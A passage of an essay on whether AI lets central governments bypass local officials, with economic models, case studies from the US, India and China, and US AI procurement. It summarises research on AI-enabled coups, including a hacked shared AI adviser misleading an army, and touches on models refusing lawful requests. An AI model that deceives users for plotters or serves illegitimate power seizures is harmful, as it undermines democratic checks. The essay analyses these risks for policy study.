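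AI could lower *c* for many more tasks. But *c* includes legal obstacles as well as wages and data, so the argument holds only if the law lets the centre replace local officials with AI, or if the centre can change or ignore the law.

### Turning local knowledge into data

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among local people. Much of it is tacit, meaning people use it but would struggle to write it down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for leaving decisions to local people. They model a firm, such as a chain of cafes with a headquarters and two local managers, so applying their results to sheriffs or mayors is an extrapolation.

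In the model, either headquarters or the managers own the cafes, and the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open. Everyone chooses how much effort to put into work such as learning what a neighbourhood wants to eat, and they put in more if they expect to keep more of the proceeds. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join the business.

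If headquarters owns both cafes, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*. A manager who owns her cafe can instead carry on alone, and her effort is then worth a fraction *α* of what it would be worth with headquarters' help. In half of the possible orders she joins before headquarters does, so what she could do alone has a weight of 1/2. In one order out of six she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, so what those two could do together has a weight of 1/6. In the remaining orders it makes no difference who owns the cafes. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort if

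*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters always makes more effort when it is the owner, so central ownership is more productive whenever this condition holds. With an invented *α* of 0.5, coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by assuming that each manager has knowledge nobody else can hold, and that her cafe is useless without it. When headquarters works with only one manager, it can no longer run the other cafe, so it has nothing to coordinate. Central ownership would then only take away the managers' option of working alone, so local ownership is better.

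AI reverses this result if it turns the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to do so by making old records searchable, learning from recordings of skilled people at work, and finding patterns that no person had noticed. The condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α* then applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to use all this data. If it has *N* similar cafes but can handle only *K* of them at a time, central ownership is better when

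*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

California has 58 counties. With an invented *α* of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of local effort by nearly 12 if the centre can handle only six counties at a time. If it can handle all 58, a little over 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* a great deal.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most telling evidence comes from the 1980s, when managers of Mrs. Fields Cookies shops took instructions from a computer system at headquarters on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". They also point to the growth of large American firms, including a rise in the four biggest retailers' share of the market from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. That is weaker evidence, because a chain can grow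 for many reasons and still leave its managers plenty of discretion.

In the model's terms, a county with its own taxes, lawyers and staff has a high *α* because it can do a lot without the centre, while a county that depends on grants has a low one. Officials who no longer decide anything would have less reason to learn about the place they serve, so even knowledge that AI could not capture might disappear over time.

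But the parties in the model agree on whichever arrangement produces the most in total. A national government may want control even if that produces less, and a constitution may forbid an arrangement that would produce more. The model can therefore explain why central administration would become more tempting, but it can't predict whether a country would adopt it.

### Goldfarb's reply

The University of Toronto economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI could centralise power in this way, but argues that it could also decentralise it. His first objection is that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, among the people who understand marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out much of what the local staff do. If AI made headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and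 manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

AI may also let one person do work that used to take a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation challenge as teams without it. He thinks platforms can coordinate small businesses where needed without taking over their decisions. Millions of small sellers already use Amazon's marketplace and Shopify for payments, deliveries and data analysis, and still decide what to sell.

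All of this depends on wide access to AI, and he argues that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect narrow access. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, which had spread faster than computers or the internet did. He expects access to stay wide if several developers keep competing and regulators allow open models, which anyone can download and run.

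Goldfarb doesn't claim decentralisation would be good. He says it could divide the public into groups that believe different things, and make cyberattacks and advanced weapons available to more people. He is also wary of drawing conclusions about socialism and planned economies from a model of a firm. By the same logic, he says, his own argument would imply a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism", and he leaves it to others to judge whether either inference is credible.

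Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that AI could instead favour local units if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to share. They still expect the centre to gain more wherever local units depend heavily on one another. So part of the disagreement is about the value of coordination, which in government varies by task. Counties can count their own ballots with little coordination, but tracking a person who moves from one county to another requires a wider system.

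Goldfarb wrote about firms too, but his reply extends easily to small governments. While the clerk of Amador County waited for state guidance, a good AI adviser could have compared the Justice Department's letter with state and federal law in an afternoon. It could do the same for a town with a part-time lawyer or a police department with a dozen officers. Expertise wouldn't give these places more money or legal powers, but many small governments comply with demands partly because they don't know whether they have to.

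### Replacing staff who might refuse

Apart from any question of knowledge, a central government may want to replace people because it depends on their cooperation. The main concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is that AI could weaken one reason governments serve their people, which is that they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Officials use their judgement when they apply the law, and police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the taxes, other governments could become less responsive too.

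Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anybody planning it. They expect governments to automate to keep up with rival countries and to cut costs. Governments will also want more control, since AI systems, if their owners can really control them, "do not form independent power bases" or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Elections might continue but change less and less as politicians rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

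They discuss the state as a whole and do not treat local government separately. But their argument extends easily to local officials, since an elected sheriff with a budget and a staff of deputies is an obvious example of an independent power base. They acknowledge that a state's need for people has never guaranteed decent government. In 1942, for example, the German occupiers needed Antwerp's police, and the police helped them.

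Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about deliberate attempts to seize power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, and the report considers AI systems that could replace them and obey one person. It doesn't assume that AI will be this obedient by default, because others will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state has real authority over the executive and could insist on loyalty, especially in a crisis. It is also hard to decide in advance what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law.

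Two of the report's points apply directly to local officials, whom it does not discuss. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use these powers fully, or selectively against opponents. Leaders could also use AI to replace employees who might refuse an order or expose it. Forethought is especially concerned about this in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In the United States, county clerks and registrars do much of the work of running elections.

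The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts and can operate robots, which was well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. A government could automate a county's paperwork long before such AI exists, so local officials might lose leverage earlier than soldiers do.

Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Those officers worked for the national government and had no local voters to support them, so people can refuse orders without having local ties. The article also points out that large bureaucracies restrain leaders by being slow, even when no official means to resist, and that AI could remove this restraint.

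Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has made the most detailed argument about the American presidency. His lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) takes up the long growth of presidential power that the historian Arthur Schlesinger described in 1973. The abstract predicts that AI will increase that power through emergency powers to deal with AI crises, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law, propaganda, weaker oversight of national security, and presidential control of the bureaucracy. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory hold that the president is entitled to direct everyone in the executive branch, but no president can supervise two million civilian employees.

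In a response, DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an Executive Functions interview with Rozenshtein, explores how automated systems might serve as a presidential "oracle" throughout the agencies, leaving human officials less to deliberate about. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" under this administration or a later one.

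This argument is about people who already work for the president. A county clerk does not, so a president who replaced every federal employee with software would still have no authority over her. The change could still affect her, because federal lawyers and officials sometimes stop improper demands before they leave Washington, and without them more would reach the counties. Local refusal would then matter more, at the same time as AI made it easier for the centre to do without local help.

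### Testing the argument against the five ties

The simplest reply to all these writers is that elections and legal powers don't depend on who does the paperwork. But that protects officials' hold on office more than it protects the work they do there. If Congress moved the checking of voter rolls to a national system, Cervantes could stay in office in Humboldt County but would no longer have any checks to refuse to carry out. That would be a local version of what Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen to elections in general.

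AI might make some local legal powers more likely to survive in court. Judge Castner distinguished New Jersey's order from King County's ban on charter flights partly by how much ICE needed what each government had blocked. If AI makes the centre less dependent on local help, judges who follow her approach will have less reason to strike down local restrictions, though those restrictions will also achieve less.

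AI could also weaken local governments more slowly, by making them depend on the centre for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI puts people out of work and the state supports them, the state gains leverage over them. Similarly, if a national government collected most of the tax on AI profits, counties and cities would need a share of it, and the centre could attach conditions. American counties have some protection because they tax property, which stays in the county, but a city that taxes wages would be much more exposed.

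Locally rooted staff are the tie that AI threatens most directly. The centre could use its own systems to do work that a county refuses to do, or supply the system that the county's office runs on. In the second case, the registrar could still tell the office to stop, but only if he found out in time, and he would have no clerks to warn him. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI would carry out an improper instruction, which researchers can test. A system that the county controls might be steadier than people in one respect, because it would not have the worries about family that Napa County's employees had.

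The fight over California's voters is an awkward case for the knowledge premise, because most of what the registrars knew was not tacit. They had up-to-date lists, and if the Justice Department had held the current rolls, software could have found many of the errors in its list in minutes. The department had sued repeatedly for complete rolls without success. The law kept this knowledge local, and better AI would not have changed that. But a single statute or court ruling could, and the counties could not then rely on Hayek's argument.

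Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that privacy law and rules requiring human oversight can keep decisions local even where centralising them would be more efficient. They also list limits on AI, such as rare cases with little data to learn from, but expect those limits to shrink. Some local knowledge probably concerns such rare cases. For example, a clerk may know that two men with the same name and birthday are cousins, which no database has recorded. Such knowledge can protect a few individuals, but it seems a weak basis for the independence of 58 counties.

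Local governments could also lose their independence by all taking advice from the same source. In one scenario in Forethought's coup report, most of an army's personnel use the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that everyone who asks hears that the coup already has wide support, and nobody organises serious opposition. If the registrars all asked one system whether they had to obey the Justice Department, a mistake or a hidden instruction in that system could mislead them all at once. This risk qualifies Goldfarb's reply. AI can free a small county from relying on the centre's experts, but counties will be independent of one another only if their advice comes from different sources.

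### Physical enforcement

A national government cannot make an arrest, hold a prisoner or move a box of ballots with software alone. AI could not have replaced the officers the federal government sent to Minneapolis, or opened a cell door in a jail whose officials refused to cooperate.

AI could still reduce the number of people needed. Homan said he could withdraw officers from Minnesota because more jails were handing people over. Much of the value of a cooperative jail is that ICE knows where to find someone. If AI could find people by combining camera footage, phone records and other data, ICE would get part of that benefit without the jail's cooperation.

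Robots could eventually weaken this reply further. Forethought's report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, a government that wants to act against a whole state's wishes will need thousands of people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse.

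### Staff who block lawful policy

Local officials who can block an abuse can also block a legitimate policy, and anyone who wants to preserve their power to refuse has to accept that some will use it this way. Southern school boards used local staff and paperwork to delay desegregation for a decade. A federal government with cheap administrators of its own might have reviewed every pupil's assignment, so that Black families did not have to appeal one child at a time.

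Forethought's policy article suggests ways to keep the benefit of refusal without relying on human staff. It recommends that legislatures set rules for how governments buy and use AI, and presents "law-following AI", which would put the law above a superior's instructions, as a promising idea. It also proposes that governments keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records, with automatic warnings to a court or a congressional committee when a system does something suspicious. Its other recommendations are to protect whistleblowers, give Congress's auditors more capacity, and help legislators and judges use AI themselves so that they can keep up with the executive.

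Logs could make some abuses easier to prove. Southern school boards kept race out of their stated reasons, whereas an AI system can leave a record of its reasoning that another system can check. But Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data. It also worries about systems that refuse too much and rules that slow a democracy's adoption of AI while its rivals go ahead.

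The article relies on Congress, the courts and civil society as checks, and doesn't mention states or cities. Its proposals could include them, for example by giving a state the right to inspect the logs of any federal system that runs in the state's offices.

The article leaves open which laws such a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action is illegal. Local government makes both questions harder, because state and national authorities often disagree about the law. At Little Rock in 1957, a system that put federal law first would have been right to ignore the governor. But the Justice Department also claimed to be enforcing federal law in the dispute over California's ballots. A system told to accept the department's reading of the law could have set those ballots aside before a judge rejected that reading.

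## Earlier computer systems that bypassed local officials

Governments used computers to bypass local officials long before they could buy AI. The FBI's computerised checks on gun buyers took over the task that Sheriff Printz had refused. Later systems sent fingerprints from American jails to ICE, replaced welfare caseworkers in Indiana with call centres, released wages for public works in the Indian state of Bihar, and reported air pollution in Chinese cities. Someone local could still refuse to cooperate with part of each system or tamper with it, though how much this mattered varied greatly.

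### Fingerprints from American jails

ICE used to identify prisoners it could deport by sending its own agents into jails or relying on sheriffs' officers. Los Angeles County's jails held more than 20,000 people, and the couple of agents ICE stationed there could not screen many of them. ICE also trained half a dozen of the sheriff's officers, but they screened only convicted prisoners who had finished their sentences, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Deportation Record Has States Reconsidering Secure Communities* (2011).

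Secure Communities, which ICE launched in March 2008, replaced this search with a database check. When local police book someone, they send the person's fingerprints, often through the state police, to the FBI, which looks for a criminal record and outstanding warrants. Under the new programme the FBI also passed the prints to the immigration authorities, who compared them with their own records. ICE could then learn who was in a jail without anyone there questioning a prisoner.

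The programme grew from 14 jurisdictions in 2008 to about 1,500 in August 2011. By June 2011 it had led to nearly 109,000 deportations. The Los Angeles sheriff's office wanted to keep it, and credited it with cutting unauthorised immigrants' share of the county's jail population from 24 to 16 per cent. But two law professors, Thomas Miles and Adam Cox, later compared crime rates across counties as the programme reached them and found no observable effect.

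Three Democratic governors turned against Secure Communities in 2011, although a president of their own party was running it. ICE had said its priority was people convicted of serious crimes. Governor Pat Quinn's staff in Illinois checked ICE's statistics and found that fewer than 20 per cent of the people it had deported from the state had such convictions, according to PBS Frontline's *Why Three Governors Challenged Secure Communities* (2011). Quinn withdrew in May, and Andrew Cuomo of New York and Deval Patrick of Massachusetts followed within weeks. Cuomo argued that the programme made witnesses afraid to talk to the police. The Illinois state police announced that they would no longer pass information between the counties and ICE. Boston's police, who had joined in 2008, continued to take part despite Patrick's decision.

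On 5 August 2011 ICE wrote to the governors that it was cancelling its Secure Communities agreements with all the states because it had decided it did not need them. Once the police had sent fingerprints to one federal agency, ICE wrote, "no agreement with the state is legally necessary" for another federal agency to receive them. Deport Nation's *ICE Says Secure Communities Will Stay Active Even if States Opt-Out* (2011) reprinted part of the letter. ICE offered to stop telling the states that had withdrawn what it found out about their prisoners, but made no other concession. It had planned to cover the whole country by the end of 2013 and did so in January of that year.

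The rule against commandeering did little to help the governors, because ICE was not asking their police to do anything new. The police already sent fingerprints to the FBI for their own purposes, such as checking whether another force wanted the person they had arrested. A state could have kept the prints from ICE only by giving up those checks, and none of the three states did.

The governors still had reason to complain about ICE's treatment of them. *Secure Communities and Privacy*, by the American privacy group EPIC, notes that ICE gave misleading guidance about whether places could opt out, and that no statute had created the programme and no regulations governed it. A lawyer for a network of day labourers' groups told Deport Nation that officials had wasted their time negotiating "sham contracts".

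ICE now knew who was in each jail, but it still needed the jail to hold them until its officers arrived. In September 2011, a month after ICE's letter, Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed an ordinance freeing its jails from any duty to honour detainers. The county released more than 40 people in early October. Supporters cited the prisoners' constitutional rights and the cost to the county, since the federal government did not pay for holding them. One county commissioner feared that a released prisoner would commit a terrible crime. San Francisco's sheriff had also said he would release low-level offenders. ICE replied that detainers were compulsory, but an appeals court rejected that reading in 2014.

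Refusing detainers made a difference, since Hausman found that sanctuary policies cut deportations by about a third. But refusing at the last step may only partly offset the automation of earlier steps. Suppose 1,000 people whom ICE could deport pass through a jail each year. If trained deputies have time to identify 200 and the jail holds them all, ICE gets 200 people. If fingerprints identify all 1,000 and the jail refuses to hold half, ICE gets 500. The figures are invented, but they show how a county can cooperate much less and still see more deportations.

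The Obama administration announced the end of Secure Communities in November 2014, but its replacement kept the fingerprint checks. President Trump restored the original programme in 2017.

### Welfare call centres in Indiana

In Indiana, the state government was the central authority, and it bypassed its own caseworkers in county welfare offices. They handled applications for food aid (SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF) and health insurance for people on low incomes (Medicaid). Each had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the process.

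Governor Mitch Daniels thought this system was wasteful and full of errors and fraud. State officials were particularly worried about caseworkers' personal relationships with recipients. One caseworker had conspired with members of an Indianapolis church to defraud the state of $62,000. But Indiana's error rates for food aid were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan.

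In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres. People then applied online or by telephone. Software divided each case into tasks and put the tasks in a queue, so applicants spoke to a different person each time they called.

State employees still made the final decision on every application, but they depended on the contractor for the file. By early 2009 the call centres had lost nearly 283,000 documents, and a single missing document could be enough for a refusal. Call-centre workers sometimes recommended turning people down to make their own work look up to date. Caseworkers had previously had some freedom to overlook a small mistake or help someone correct it, though never a formal power to refuse orders from the state capital. The new system removed most of that freedom.

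In 2008, an 80-year-old woman in Terre Haute lost her Medicaid payment because she did not phone on the appointed day, when she was in hospital with heart failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana’s bumpy road to privatization*. A caseworker who knew her might have learned she was in hospital before stopping the payment.

The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, and the state then halted the expansion because of the problems. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the change in enrolment in these counties with the change in the other 33, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but enrolment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the rollout.

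One year after automation, enrolment was 15 per cent lower in SNAP, 24 per cent lower in TANF and 4 per cent lower in Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. The programmes lost similar shares of new applicants but different shares of existing recipients. Medicaid recipients generally had to prove that they still qualified once a year, while TANF recipients had to do so every six months and report every change in income in between. If each contact with the call centre carried a hypothetical extra 5 per cent risk of losing benefits, the extra risk over a year would be 5 per cent for someone with one contact and about 19 per cent for someone with four.

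People with lower incomes, less education and more disabilities were the most likely to drop out when they had to renew. Among new applicants, the obstacles mainly deterred people who were less needy, so the system targeted benefits better at the first application but worse at renewal. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 per cent lower than in the others.

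Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009 and later said that replacing caseworkers with call centres "just didn't work". The state moved decisions back to local offices and let people meet caseworkers again, but kept parts of the new technology and the subcontractor that had run the call centres. Wrongful denials and closures of food aid had more than doubled after automation, to about 13 per cent of cases. In 2010 they were down to 4 per cent, less than half the national average.

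IBM blamed a surge in applications and a shortage of caseworkers, while the state blamed IBM's management of the subcontractor. The later results suggest that the technology could work well when local staff were there to deal with problems. They also make it hard to say how much of the original damage came from automation and how much from poor management.

The failure spread widely because one contractor served all 59 counties. Previously, a disorganised welfare office would have harmed only people in its own county, but now the same backlog affected places hundreds of kilometres apart.

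### Wages for village work in Bihar

India's rural employment scheme guaranteed each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The national government paid for it and village councils ran it. In Bihar, a village council received money in advance. When the money ran out, the council had to ask the block, the next level up, for more. The block passed approved requests to the district. Only the district could release more money, and this took three months on average.

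District officials used this step to bargain, and many took a cut. In a survey, village heads estimated that officials extracted between a fifth and a third of the scheme's spending. The state told districts to top up any account that fell below 100,000 rupees, but officials delayed doing so. This was safe because delays were common and a deliberate one was hard to prove.

State officials responded by taking the blocks and districts out of the approval process for wages. Village officials would enter the names of people who had worked and the amounts due, and software would release the money automatically. District officials could delay a payment, but according to *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020), they "did not have the authority to directly resist" a change that removed them.

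It was hard to predict whether this would reduce theft. Village officials were the ones who could steal directly, often by claiming wages for "ghost workers" who did not exist, and their superiors demanded a share. In a simplified version of the problem, a village head who steals a rupee pays a share *t* to his superiors. Auditors catch him with probability *p*, which costs him *F* rupees. Stealing is worthwhile if

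1 − *t* > *p* × *F*.

Removing the superiors lowers *t*, so the village head keeps more of what he steals. But he must now name every worker before the money arrives, while people still remember who did the work, so *p* rises. With invented values of *t* = 0.5, *p* = 0.1 and *F* = 4, stealing is worthwhile. If *t* falls to zero, stealing is still worthwhile when *p* rises to 0.2, but not when *p* rises to 0.3.

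Banerjee and colleagues tested the reform from September 2012 to March 2013 in an area with 33 million people. They chose 69 blocks at random to use the new system and compared them with 126 that kept the old one.

Spending fell by 24 per cent in the blocks with the new system. A survey of 9,670 households found no matching fall in the work people did, and even a small rise. The number of ghost workers fell by about 5 per cent. Officials involved in the scheme had to declare their wealth, and the median official in the reformed blocks later declared at least 14 per cent less than the median official elsewhere. Few of the surveyed households had worked on the scheme during those months, so the survey alone would be weak evidence that theft fell, but its agreement with the records of spending, ghost workers and officials' wealth makes the evidence much stronger.

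One of the researchers, Santhosh Mathew, had helped design the reform as the senior civil servant in charge of rural development in Bihar. He had a stake in its success, but the random choice of blocks limited how much he could influence the result.

Workers benefited much less than the national treasury. They had been waiting about 70 days for their wages in the autumn of 2012, and the reform added another 46. Most village councils lacked the equipment or skills to use the software, so their officials travelled to the block office to enter the names. Fewer than a fifth of the councils had used the system to request money by December, and about 60 per cent had by April.

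Village officials could therefore still delay a payment by entering the names late, though most who did so probably had practical reasons. Blocks and districts still controlled the money for materials, but their most effective response was to lobby the state government. The state knew that spending had fallen and delays had increased, but the household survey was not finished. District officials could therefore plausibly argue that the reform was ruining the scheme, and the state cancelled the reform after seven months.

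The national government was more interested in the savings. It had been encouraging other states to make similar changes, and it used the Bihar results to justify extending the changes across the country in 2015. The national version also paid wages straight into workers' accounts. Labour spending fell by 19 per cent in the year a district adopted it and stayed lower for several years, so officials do not seem to have found a way round it. But Banerjee and colleagues had no household survey for the national rollout, so they inferred from Bihar that the savings came from reduced theft. They can't rule out that some came from people not getting work or wages they should have received.

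The reform helped some local officials. Elected village heads no longer had to bargain with their superiors for wage money, though they had more paperwork. A county might benefit similarly if a national computer system let it bypass a hostile state government.

### Pollution monitors in China

Chinese city leaders had a reason to underreport air pollution. The central government judged them partly on pollution and partly on economic growth, and cutting pollution could mean slowing local factories. Until 2012, each city's environmental bureau collected its own readings and sent them to the capital without any independent check.

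Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected the monitors to a national network that sent it readings in real time, and it published those readings every hour. Officials could no longer leave out the worst days or write down a lower number. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities to see whether reported pollution jumped on the day each city joined the network. Thompson had looked for a similar jump where sheriffs won just over half the vote.

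Reported levels of PM10, tiny particles that people can breathe in, rose immediately after the switch by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 per cent of the average level after it. Satellite measurements of haze did not change, and the stations measured PM10 with the same equipment as before, so someone had evidently been under-reporting it. Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 had clearly under-reported their pollution. These tended to be poorer and more polluted.

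The jump was even larger among cities that waited for the official deadline, so it is unlikely to be explained by some cities choosing to switch in a convenient season. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024) rechecked the study in *Replication*. Using different weather records, they found a change in the satellite data for some of the stations, but it was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample.

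Residents seem to have used the better information. Monthly searches for face masks on Baidu, China's main search engine, roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. The government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time, so the new readings may not have caused all of the increase.

The monitors still had to sample the air in the cities whose leaders were embarrassed by the readings. Some local officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment. So in 2016 the central government took maintenance away from the cities. Because it did not have enough technicians for nearly 1,500 stations, it hired six companies. It spread each company's stations over several provinces to keep the company from becoming too close to local officials.

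City governments found a legal way to get close to the monitoring companies, which was to give them local contracts for other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) reports that after the reform, a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to have given its monitoring company such a contract. The rate before the reform was 12.5 per cent. Only cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion did this.

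After a company won such a contract, the pollution it reported for that city fell, but satellite readings did not. The city also punished fewer air polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor, compared with those further away. It did not become more lenient about noise or water pollution.

Fisman and colleagues infer a secret exchange of favours from these patterns but have no record of anyone agreeing to one. A company that already worked in a city might have won extra business honestly, but that would not explain why reported pollution then fell. However, satellites measure pollution near the ground less precisely than monitors do and could have missed a real improvement.

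American local governments seem to have found their own way to evade pollution monitors. The economists Mu, Rubin and Zou examined more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where groups of monitors shut down more often on days when counties had warned of bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, the sampling rate fell by a third on days with warnings. Officials may have deliberately turned off the same monitor during a huge traffic jam in 2013.

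City leaders in China used the discretion they had left to protect their careers at residents' expense. Bypassing them gave residents more accurate information about the air, at least for a time. It is unclear how much of that improvement lasted after the cities made deals with the monitoring companies.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of these systems used a modern AI model, and each did a narrow job. An AI system could read an application, decide whether to approve it and check the records of the office that sent it. An official who objected would then have fewer chances to intervene.

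ICE's 2011 argument would apply to AI with little change, because it was about which government held the data. If a county used a federal AI service to process welfare claims, federal agencies might say the county had already handed over its files voluntarily. A statute or a carefully written contract could forbid agencies from reusing those files. But a county that relied on the service every day would find it hard to leave, just as Illinois could not easily give up the FBI's checks. The Justice Department had no comparable source of complete voter rolls in 2026, so it had to sue for them.

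Chinese local officials could tamper with the readings because the central government needed a physical sensor in their city. Tampering with a welfare file or a voter roll that was already in a national database would be harder. Village officials in Bihar could cause delays because they had to type in the names, but an AI system might read the names from a photograph of the attendance sheet. Cook County was in a stronger position because software could not hold a prisoner for ICE.

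Indiana is a poor guide to how well AI would perform, because its call centres could not answer enough calls or read enough documents, and modern AI models can do both cheaply. The models could still repeat the damage if officials told them to cut off everyone with a missing document. But if they made fewer mistakes, they might put local staff out of work for much longer. Daniels brought caseworkers back because the system had failed in public, and a governor with a better system would have had much less reason to do so.

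The bypassed officials also differed in their political independence. Indiana's caseworkers and Bihar's district officials worked for the state governments that bypassed them, and Chinese city leaders depended on their superiors for promotion. Only Secure Communities bypassed officials with their own voters and legal powers. Together with the FBI's gun checks, it provides some evidence that a central government can bypass elected officials when it already holds the necessary data, but two American examples cannot show how often this would work elsewhere.

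Researchers could measure what these systems did because they had independent evidence for comparison: 33 Indiana counties that never switched, a household survey in Bihar, and satellite data in China. A national government that introduced an AI system everywhere on the same day, and kept the only records of its decisions, would make such comparisons almost impossible. It could avoid this by starting with a random group of places, as Bihar did, and letting outsiders collect their own data.

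The older systems also could not judge an order. A fingerprint database returns a match whether ICE wants to find a murderer or someone stopped for a broken tail light. An AI model can process both the order and the law that governs it, so its developers could train it to decline unlawful orders, but the government that bought the system might be able to undo that training.

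## How governments now buy AI for state and local administration

A national government may be able to rewrite the instructions of an AI system in a county office, depending on the contract and on who runs the computers. It matters who signs the contract, who sets the instructions and permitted uses, who can switch the system off, and who holds the data and the logs of what people asked the system and what it did. A county that cannot see its own logs may never learn that somebody has changed the instructions.

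By late 2026 the national governments of the United States, Germany and Brazil seem to have chosen little of the AI their states and cities use. The US government offers discounts that states can ignore, Germany is planning a shared platform, and Brazil's national judicial council mostly regulates the AI that state courts build or buy. The US government has gone much further in collecting state and local data. It often does this by data matching, in which a program uses fixed rules to compare names, birth dates and numbers in two files. AI systems instead use models that learn from examples, and the newest can read documents and write text.

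### Washington's AI discounts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's buying, started OneGov in 2025 to replace hundreds of separate agency contracts. GSA's *OneGov IT* describes this as the government "acting as one buyer". That August, GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. FedScoop reported that state and local governments can order from it too. But the best prices were for federal agencies, which paid OpenAI $1 each for a year of ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk.

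In September 2026 GSA announced a OneGov discount that lets states and cities buy OpenAI's models at half the usual usage price, with no access fee or minimum order. Anthropic offers them 40 per cent off until January 2029, according to GSA's *Buy SI* page, updated on 25 November ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the agency's new name for AI). The offers from Google, xAI and Perplexity, at less than 50 cents per agency, were still only for federal buyers.

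It is unclear how many states and cities have accepted these deals. In its September announcement, GSA said its AI deals had reached about 3.5 million federal employees, but it gave no figure for state or local employees. Even federal agencies don't have to take part. Zach Whitman, a GSA official, described the agreements as mainly a way to draw agencies' attention to some options, according to Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026).

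A state that orders from the schedule signs its own contract with the seller. Under GSA's standard clause for such orders, the federal government is not responsible if the seller fails to perform. The state accepts most of the schedule's terms and can add its own if they do not conflict. Buying at a federal discount therefore doesn't put federal officials in charge of the system or give them its logs.

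The federal government can still influence the AI that state and local governments buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. In March 2026 GSA proposed contract terms that would stop a model from refusing a lawful government request because of its maker's policies. The proposal covered only federal purchases, but a company that changed its model to suit its largest customer might sell the same model to a county.

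GSA can also remove a product from its catalogue. In February 2026 it dropped Anthropic after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A state could still have bought Claude elsewhere, and GSA had relisted the company by November.

GSA launched USAi in August 2025. The service lets federal agencies try models from several companies in an environment that GSA manages, with dashboards and usage statistics, CDO Magazine reported. Only federal agencies can use it. If county offices used it too, Washington would have much more control, because a federal agency would run the service, hold the usage records and be able to end a county's access.

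### Checking voters' citizenship with SAVE

States have been much quicker to use a federal database to check their voters. The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system dates from 1986 and was built to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs it (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*).

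In 2025 the Trump administration connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states submit their whole voter rolls at once. This kind of data matching does not require AI. By June 2026 at least 25 states had used SAVE to check about 67 million registrations, according to AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026).

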